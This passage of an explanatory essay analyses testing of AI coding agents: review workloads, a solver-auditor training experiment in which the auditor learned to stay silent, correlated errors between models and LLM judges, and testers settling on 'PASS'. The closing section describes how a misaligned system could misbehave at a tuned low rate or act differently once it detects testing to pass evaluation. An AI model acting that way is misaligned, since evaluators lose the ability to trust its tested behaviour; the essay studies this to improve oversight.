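After the tool took over, reviewers seem to have done as much careful work as before and run out of time for the rest, rather than relaxed. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The number of pull requests with a human comment must therefore have risen by roughly two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The number of changes that no person reviewed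 rose about ninefold.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports similar evidence. Its interviews suggest that reviewers turn to AI because they have too many changes to review, but its survey provides no evidence that AI review solves this problem. Most respondents had not left reviewing entirely to AI. When an AI had commented on a change, 89% checked whether its comments were valid. Between 13% and 23% used AI to write review comments autonomously.

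The extra changes did no obvious damage at He and colleagues' company. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but programmers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, which may take longer when fewer people read the code. He and colleagues also caution that their measures miss incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain.

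The reviewers who looked at AI-written changes don't seem to have been lenient. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion. They were about as likely to get a human review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites another analysis, of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-written code. He et al. found no difference in the number of rounds, so the extra attention may take different forms in different places.

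The evidence from open-source AI projects is similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, the same as before coding agents were in use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, whom the study calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% at the start of 2024 to below 30%. Their work was therefore already getting less review than other people's before they had agents to write it.

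Human review may not need to be very thorough to keep programmers careful. In *Game-theoretic Analysis of Development Practices*, Gavidia-Calderon, Sarro and colleagues modelled a team in the habit of writing quick, messy code. In their model, adding one reviewer who catches only 25% of the shortcuts is enough to make careful code worthwhile. Similarly, the tester in the inspection game who promises to check 26% of versions would catch only 21% of careless work, but that is enough to deter it. Both results come from models, and Gavidia-Calderon and colleagues complain that game-theoretic models of software development are rarely based on data from real projects.

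An automated reviewer may deter shortcuts less than a person who examines a random selection of changes, even if both catch 25% of shortcuts. The person could catch any kind of shortcut, while a tool with fixed rules may catch the same kinds every time. A programmer who has learned which kinds the tool flags can take the others without being caught.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

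When the tester is a learned system, training determines how hard it looks for faults. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, one language model, the solver, either writes code for a programming problem or declines to answer. Another, the auditor, can write one test that it expects the code to fail, or stay silent. The researchers then use the problem's own tests to decide whether the code is correct. Their default rewards are:

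| Outcome | Solver | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Solver declines | 0.1 | none |
| Correct code, auditor silent | 1 | 0.05 |
| Correct code, auditor wrongly rejects it | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong code, auditor exposes it | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong code, auditor's test misses the fault | 0.1 | −0.15 |
| Wrong code, auditor silent | 0.1 | 0 |

When Agarwal and colleagues kept these rewards fixed, the auditor almost stopped checking. Partway through training, it stayed silent on 99.7% of answers. They attribute this to the paradox of the inspection game, in which a more reliable solver gives the auditor less reason to check.

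The rewards may be another reason for the auditor's silence. On separate test problems, about 60% of this solver's answers were still wrong at the end of training, so there were plenty of faults to find. But the auditor loses nothing by staying silent when the code is wrong, while it loses 0.15 if it tries to expose the fault and fails. Suppose 60% of answers are wrong and the auditor's tests wrongly reject 20% of correct ones. An attempt then earns more than silence only if the auditor can expose at least 28% of faults. (The auditor also loses 2 for a badly formed test, which makes silence even more attractive.) Once the auditor is silent, a wrong answer earns the solver 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver loses nothing by guessing.

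The adaptive version described earlier drew its rewards from a pool of eight sets. One set penalised the auditor 0.35 for staying silent about wrong code and 1.25 for a test that missed the fault. The researchers compared this version with the fixed default rewards, a fixed reward for simple correctness, and a solver trained alone. The share of problems with a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29% with the adaptive rewards and ended between 60% and 62% in each of the other three cases.

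Much of this improvement came from declining to answer. When the researchers forced the trained solver to answer every problem on a separate programming benchmark, it failed 85% of the time, about the same as the original model. On the problems it would have declined, it failed 99% of the time. Training therefore taught the solver to recognise problems it would get wrong, but seems to have done little to improve its ability to solve new problems. When allowed to decline, it solved fewer problems on this benchmark than the solver trained with the fixed reward for correctness. A developer that loses customers when its agent declines a task might prefer the version that guesses.

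The researchers also paired solvers and auditors from different stages of training. They scored each pair by how much its results were worth to the person in charge, from 1 for correct code that the auditor accepts to −1 for a fault that the auditor misses.

| | Original auditor | Final auditor |
|---|---|---|
| **Original solver** | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| **Final solver** | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Most of the gain came from the solver. An auditor can be valuable during training by removing the incentive for careless answers, even if it adds little once the solver has learned to avoid them. But each method had only one training run, and the programming problems came with tests that could settle every dispute.

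For tasks without such tests, Agarwal and colleagues propose that a judge, who could be a person, review every answer the auditor flags and a random sample of the rest. Neither model is told which answers are in the sample, and a fault the judge finds there can lower the rewards of both, so the auditor can't avoid all risk by flagging nothing.

The random sample also gives an estimate of how many faults the auditor misses. Suppose the auditor flags 100 answers out of 1,000, and the judge agrees that 60 of these are wrong. The judge also reviews a random 5% of the other 900, which is 45 answers, and finds 3 wrong. Each of those 3 stands for 20, so the auditor probably missed about 60 faults and found only about half of the total. Unlike planted faults, these are the solver's own. But an estimate from 3 cases is rough, and one more or one fewer would change it by 20. The researchers did not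 test this scheme, and it depends on a judge who can recognise faults that the auditor missed.

### Who sets the threshold

An automated tester acts on the rewards and settings someone gives it. Whoever configures it decides how many tests to run and how suspicious a result must be to block a release, and these choices can matter more than the quality of the tester.

Suppose 5% of versions have a fault, and a false alarm costs the developer $10,000 in delay. At a lenient threshold, the tool blocks 40% of faulty versions and 2% of sound ones. At a strict threshold, it blocks 80% of faulty versions and 20% of sound ones. The strict threshold therefore stops faults in another 2% of versions, but it also delays another 17.1% of versions that are sound, which costs the developer an average of $1,710 per version. If a fault does $500,000 in harm, the strict threshold prevents an average of $10,000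 of harm per version, which easily justifies the delays. But a developer that bears only 4% of the harm saves just $400 per version, so it chooses the lenient threshold. Cheaper computing wouldn't change that choice, because the cost of running the tool isn't part of the calculation.

Other owners would choose different thresholds. A customer that bore both the whole loss and the cost of the delays would want the strict one. A tester paid for every alarm would choose a stricter one still, including for faults too trivial to justify a delay. A developer that can loosen the threshold the night before a deadline has much the same power as one that can dismiss its tester. To judge whose interests an automated tester serves, an outsider therefore needs to know who can change its settings, who bears the losses from its mistakes and whether anyone else sees the changes.

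Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company they studied began approving some changes automatically after an AI review, without waiting for a person. That may have been sensible for routine changes. But the company measured its success by the number of completed pull requests, which rises when approval gets easier and doesn't measure how many people read the code. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without a human reviewer.

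## What if developer and tester make the same mistakes?

A language model that reviews code may have learned from much the same data as the model that wrote it. If neither has learned that a certain command is dangerous, the coding agent will run it and the reviewer will approve it. The correlation, ρ, measures how strongly a developer's mistakes are related to a tester's. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are identical.

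Suppose the developer and the tester each miss half of all faults. If their misses are independent, 25% of faults get past both. If their misses have correlation ρ, the share is 25% × (1 + ρ), which is 37.5% at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 1 it is 50%, and the tester finds nothing that the developer hasn't already found.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers train most large language models on much of the public internet, so an error that many websites repeat can end up in all of them. The developer might also build its coding agent on a model that it buys from another company, and the tester might build its automated reviewer on the same model. A shared specification can mislead both sides too. If the instructions for tidying up a project don't mention files that other programs still use, the developer may let the agent delete them and the tester may count the deletion as correct. If the same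 engineer builds the system and writes the tests, they are unlikely to test for a situation they never considered while building it.

Even people with nothing in common will tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all faults are easy and anyone misses them 10% of the time, while the other half are hard and anyone misses them 90% of the time. The developer and tester each miss half of all faults on average. If they work independently, both miss an easy fault 1% of the time and a hard one 81% of the time. On average, both miss a fault 41% of the time, compared with 25% if all faults were equally hard to find, which gives a ρ of 0.64.

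### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers of safety-critical systems once hoped that separate teams would make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the vote fails on about three inputs in a million.

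The classic test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

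The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared at both universities, so one department's teaching can't explain them. The specification is also an unlikely cause, because the researchers had corrected the ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment.

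About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and ordinary tests catch most one-off slips, leaving the faults that people tend to share. If so, a developer and a tester may look independent when they compare their easy faults but still share most of the faults that reach users.

The experiment covered one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults. The researchers concluded that a voting system may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but that doesn't make it useless. Some supporters of the method objected, and the researchers complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements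 about their work.

A developer also can't easily prove that its own case is an exception. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption of independence at very high levels of reliability. Suppose two programs each fail on one input in 1,000, and the developer claims that they fail together on only one in a million. By the rule of three, checking this directly takes about three million trials without a joint failure, as many as a single program would need to support the same failure rate.

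### Do language models fail together?

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with five coding-agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million further tests, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Programs from different agent systems often had the same failures. Of the 158 such pairs in which both programs had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same tests.

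Most of the shared failures came from one geometry problem. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But these numbers are almost exactly what one would expect if 18 programs shared a fault that made them fail the same 419 tests and voting removed every other failure. Voting protected users from the worst program, which failed more than 10,000 tests by itself, but not from a fault that two of the three programs shared.

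A broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern in 12 models' solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped more on inputs at the limits of what a problem permits, such as the largest allowed input, which are often the cases a tester most needs to get right.

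Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would probably agree more often than chance too.

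The two studies' findings about better models seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. But Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer, while Nogueira and colleagues measured whether two programs failed the same tests. Better models might therefore write programs that fail fewer of the same tests, yet still agree more often when both misunderstand a question.

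Some other figures are weaker evidence of shared blind spots than they seem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome of each question is the same for every model. If half the events happen, two sets of forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, will have errors with a correlation of 0.8 even if the forecasts are unrelated to each other and to the events.

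### Models that judge similar models

Developers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues tested this practice by grading other models against a judge model's own answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones.

Suppose, for example, that a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and marks a model's answer correct when it matches its own. When the judge and a model are both wrong, they choose the same answer 60% of the time. A weaker model answers 70% of questions correctly, and its mistakes include every question the judge gets wrong. It scores 82%, made up of the 70% it got right and the 12% where it gave the same wrong answer as the judge. A stronger model answers 90% correctly, and all its mistakes are on questions the judge also gets wrong. It loses credit on the 10% of questions that only the judge gets wrong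 and gains 6% for shared wrong answers, so it scores 86%. The measured difference between the models is therefore 4 percentage points, although the real difference is 20.

The effect extends beyond models from one company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), nine judges graded 39 models' answers to questions with known answers, and every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges scored models from their own families more generously, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Many of these effects were small, but they can change a ranking when the top scores are close.

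So when a judge and a model agree, we can't tell why from the agreement alone. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that two models may agree because each reasoned its way to the answer, because both saw the test questions in training, or because they inherited the same habits.

A model can also inherit a mistake from the code it is supposed to test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, asked five models to write programs, kept the faulty ones and had the models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code found 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without it. Telling the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference. The researchers chose faults that were hard to expose, so detection rates in ordinary use may be higher. But the gap could determine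 whether checking deters carelessness, because in the earlier inspection game a check had to find more than 20% of faults to make careless work unprofitable.

Similarity between developer and tester doesn't always hurt. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that test suites built around language models missed faults in human-written code much more often than faults in model-written code. The models' errors were more clustered than the human ones. A tester that resembles the developer may therefore be good at finding the developer's typical mistakes, provided it recognises them as mistakes.

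### Shared blind spots in the testing game

In Feijs's game, when a developer and a tester do work of the same quality, the developer wins if the fault is in the part of the coding agent that the tester doesn't concentrate on. With independent choices, this happens half the time. But if both think file editing deserves more attention than package installation, the fault will be in package installation and the tester will miss it. Suppose they concentrate on the same part with probability (1 + ρ)/2. With a reward of R = 4, the payoffs become:

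| | Tester: poor | Tester: quality |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer: poor** | 2 + 2ρ, 2 − 2ρ | 0, 3 |
| **Developer: quality** | 3, 0 | 1 + 2ρ, 1 − 2ρ |

When ρ is below 0.5, quality work is still the dominant choice for both players, so the only equilibrium is for both to do it. When ρ is above 0.5, one player gains by switching in every cell. If both do quality work, the tester's payoff is negative, so the tester does better by switching to poor work. The developer then gains by switching to poor work too, since 2 + 2ρ is more than 3. Once the developer does poor work, the tester can get a payoff of 3 by testing well, and the developer then does better by returning to quality work.

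The tester stops being careful first because a careful developer leaves only a subtle fault, probably in the part that the tester also neglects. Careful testing then raises the tester's chance of winning from zero to (1 − ρ)/2, which increases its average reward by 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8 that is 0.4, less than the 1 deducted for the effort. While the tester is careful, careful work raises the developer's average reward by 2(1 + ρ), or 3.6 at the same ρ, so the developer has good reason to stay careful until the tester stops.

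In the mixed equilibrium, the developer does quality work with a probability x that leaves the tester indifferent. By testing well, the tester gains 1 + 2ρ when the developer does poor work and loses 2ρ − 1 when the developer does quality work. These balance when

(1 − x)(1 + 2ρ) = x(2ρ − 1), which gives x = (1 + 2ρ)/(4ρ).

The same reasoning from the developer's side gives a probability of (2ρ − 1)/(4ρ) that the tester does quality work. The table shows the results.

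| ρ | Developer does quality work | Tester does quality work | Released with an obvious fault | Released with a subtle fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 92% | 8% | 6% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 81% | 19% | 14% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 19% | 75% |

As ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the share of versions that pass rises from 70% to 96%. This happens because the tester almost stops testing carefully, but a manager might think the systems had improved.

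In practice, the change would probably be less sudden. The game has only two levels of effort, and it assumes both players know ρ. A tester that doesn't realise it shares the developer's blind spots might keep working hard, although it would still miss the same faults.

A larger reward can restore the tester's effort. Quality work is the tester's dominant strategy when the tester's reward is more than 2/(1 − ρ), which is 10 at ρ = 0.8, and the developer then does quality work too. But 90% of versions still reach users with a subtle fault, because the tester is looking carefully in the wrong place. Lowering ρ to 0.4 would reduce this share to 70% with the original reward of 4.

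### What a different tester is worth

In the earlier example of a coding agent with a possible $8 million fault, the second week of testing prevented $200,000 in expected harm, assuming its results were independent of the first week's. If a new tester does the second week's work and the two testers' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, that week prevents only $200,000 × (1 − ρ) in expected harm.

At ρ = 0.7 this is $60,000, so hiring a tester who charges $40,000 yields a net gain of $20,000. A tester with ρ = 0.3 would prevent $140,000 in losses and be the better choice at any price below $120,000. A less skilled tester can also be worth more if they make different mistakes. An independent tester who finds only 30% of faults would prevent $120,000 in losses, twice as much as the tester with ρ = 0.7, who finds 50%.

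Writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have greatly reduced that cost. But the resulting versions may differ only superficially. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt had little effect on which tests a program failed. Changing the programming language made a little more difference, and changing the model made more.

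Adding different models for variety is a mistake if they are much worse, because two poor reviewers can outvote an excellent one. Same-model groups of five gained less from voting than mixed groups did, but their average reliability was higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.91. This is probably because the strongest models produced more of the programs that passed the researchers' initial filter, so more of the same-model groups came from those models.

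Buying a tester from another company is also an unreliable way to get different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, after adjusting for differences such as accuracy. A customer would do better to try several testers on known faults and choose a combination that misses few of them. Sometimes changing the procedure is enough. The results of Konstantinou and colleagues suggest having a model write its tests before it sees the code, which takes almost no extra effort.

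Human testers may add more variety, but they are slower and more expensive. They make the most sense for failures that do serious harm and that automated testers are likely to all miss. A company can use similar automated testers for routine faults, where an extra search adds little.

Unnoticed correlation also makes a system look safer than it is. A customer can estimate how many faults remain by comparing two testers' lists. If each finds 40 faults and 16 are on both lists, each has found 40% of the other's faults, which suggests a total of 100. But if ρ = 0.5, two testers who each find 40 of 100 faults will have about 28 in common, and the same calculation gives a total of 57. Since the testers found 52 between them, the customer would estimate that only 5 remain, when the true number is 48.

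### Paying testers to agree

A customer who can't judge the results may pay two testers only when their reports agree. Suppose 40% of versions have a fault. A careful check costs a tester 3 and always gives the right answer, while reporting a PASS without looking costs nothing. The customer pays each tester 10 if the reports agree and nothing otherwise.

| | Tester B: check | Tester B: say PASS |
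|---|---|---|
| **Tester A: check** | 7, 7 | 3, 6 |
| **Tester A: say PASS** | 6, 3 | 10, 10 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both testers to check, and also for both to say PASS every time. The testers prefer the second, in which they do no work and the customer pays for worthless reports, whereas everyone in the minimum-effort game preferred the equilibrium with more work. Tester A will check only if it is at least 87.5% sure that B will. If faults occur in fewer than 30% of versions, both checking is not an equilibrium, because a tester who always says PASS will agree with a careful colleague often enough to do better by not checking.

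The testers can reach the bad equilibrium without communicating, because "PASS" is an obvious answer for both to settle on. Two automated testers with the same training may settle on a less obvious answer just as easily.

Harth-Kitzerow and Munilla Garrido (2022), in *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace*, study this problem in a setting where a small device pays a nearby computer, the contractor, to find objects in images. The device sends some of the images to a second computer, the verifier, and compares the answers. The contractor and verifier can both save effort by always reporting that there is no object. The researchers note the same two equilibria, one in which both are honest and one in which both are dishonest.

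Their main remedy is to fine whoever gives a wrong answer and to pay whoever exposes it the usual reward plus a bounty. In the example with two testers, a tester whose colleague always says PASS gets 10 for doing the same. If it checks instead, it now earns the 10 even when the two reports differ. After the cost of checking, that leaves it with 7, plus the bounty in the 40% of cases where there is a fault. A bounty above 7.5 therefore removes the bad equilibrium. (In the researchers' payoff table, an honest player gets the bounty whenever the other cheats, so 3 would be enough. But a tester can expose a shortcut only when it produces a wrong answer.)

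Random assignment makes private deals between verifier and contractor harder. The device and the contractor jointly draw a verifier from a list, and the verifier and contractor don't learn each other's identity. Sampling reduces the work of verification, since 44 random checks have a 99% chance of catching a contractor who cheats on 10% of images.

If a verifier's answer differs from the contractor's, the accused contractor can send the image to two more random verifiers and is cleared if both support its answer. The verifier can then appeal in the same way, and the process can continue until no verifiers are left. The researchers say this guarantees the right result if more than half of the available verifiers are not colluding.

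That guarantee can fail even without collusion if verifiers make the same mistakes. If 70% of verifiers make the same mistake on an image, a contractor with the right answer has only a 9% chance that two randomly chosen verifiers will both support it. The scheme also requires a calculation with the same correct output every time, which fixed object-detection software can provide. But many requests to a coding agent have several acceptable answers, so testers may disagree even when they are honest or agree even when they are careless.

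### When the tested system is a player

The games so far treat the system as something the developer builds and the tester examines. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) add the system as a player whose behaviour may depend on the test. For this, training only has to produce a system that behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and the system doesn't need consciousness or desires. They compare this with weeds that evolved to resemble crops because farmers pulled up the ones that looked different.

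Their simple evaluation game has an evaluator and a system that may be misaligned, meaning it behaves as if it has a goal the evaluator doesn't want. The evaluator tests one copy of the system, sees whether it complies or misbehaves, and then decides whether to release the system. If the evaluator releases it, another copy acts in real use. A misaligned system gets 0 if the evaluator doesn't release it and 1 if it misbehaves in use. In the basic version, the system can't tell testing from use, so it must follow the same rule in both.

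In the main example, an evaluator runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never writes insecure code in a test. The evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1%, it would almost never pass, so passing would reduce the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000.

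The result is quite different if the misaligned assistant's rate of misbehaviour, p, is the one that gives it the highest payoff. If good behaviour in use is worth nothing to it, this is the p that maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

the chance of passing times the number of insecure programs it would write afterwards. The best p is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and writes about 10 insecure programs in use. A clean result lowers the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%.

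Extra testing still helps by limiting the harm from misaligned systems that pass, though it doesn't catch more of them. With 2,000 tests, the best p is about half as large, so a misaligned assistant is still 37% likely to pass but writes only about 5 insecure programs. The harm is inversely proportional to the number of tests, like the expected harm of A/n in the earlier model of a developer acting alone, so the efficient number of tests can be calculated in the same way.

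That conclusion depends on the system being unable to tell testing from use. If it always can, it no longer has to follow one rule in both, and even a million clean tests reveal nothing about how a misaligned system would behave after release. (They can still show what the system is able to do.)

In the intermediate case, the system sometimes sees a sign that could appear only in testing or only in use. If such signs are common in use, their absence suggests a test. A misaligned system may then do best to comply whenever it sees no sign, and if it does, it will pass however many tests the evaluator runs. If signs are instead common in tests and rare in use, their absence suggests real use. A misaligned system may then misbehave in a test that has no sign, and extra tests can catch it. An evaluator with money to spend should therefore consider making its tests more like real use before buying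 more of the same tests.

The evaluator must also be able to recognise harmful behaviour. Kovařík and colleagues consider a misaligned system with an added option that serves its goal but looks like good behaviour to the evaluator. No amount of testing then gives the system a reason to comply fully. If the developer and the tester overlook the same kind of harmful behaviour, that behaviour gives the system such an option.

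The researchers describe these models as illustrations and warn against concluding from the basic version that enough tests can make the harm as small as one likes. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no case in which an AI system's own strategic behaviour had made a test fail and led to significant harm. Some people would therefore wait for stronger evidence before redesigning tests, but the researchers reply that successful deception might go unnoticed at first and that better tests take time to develop.
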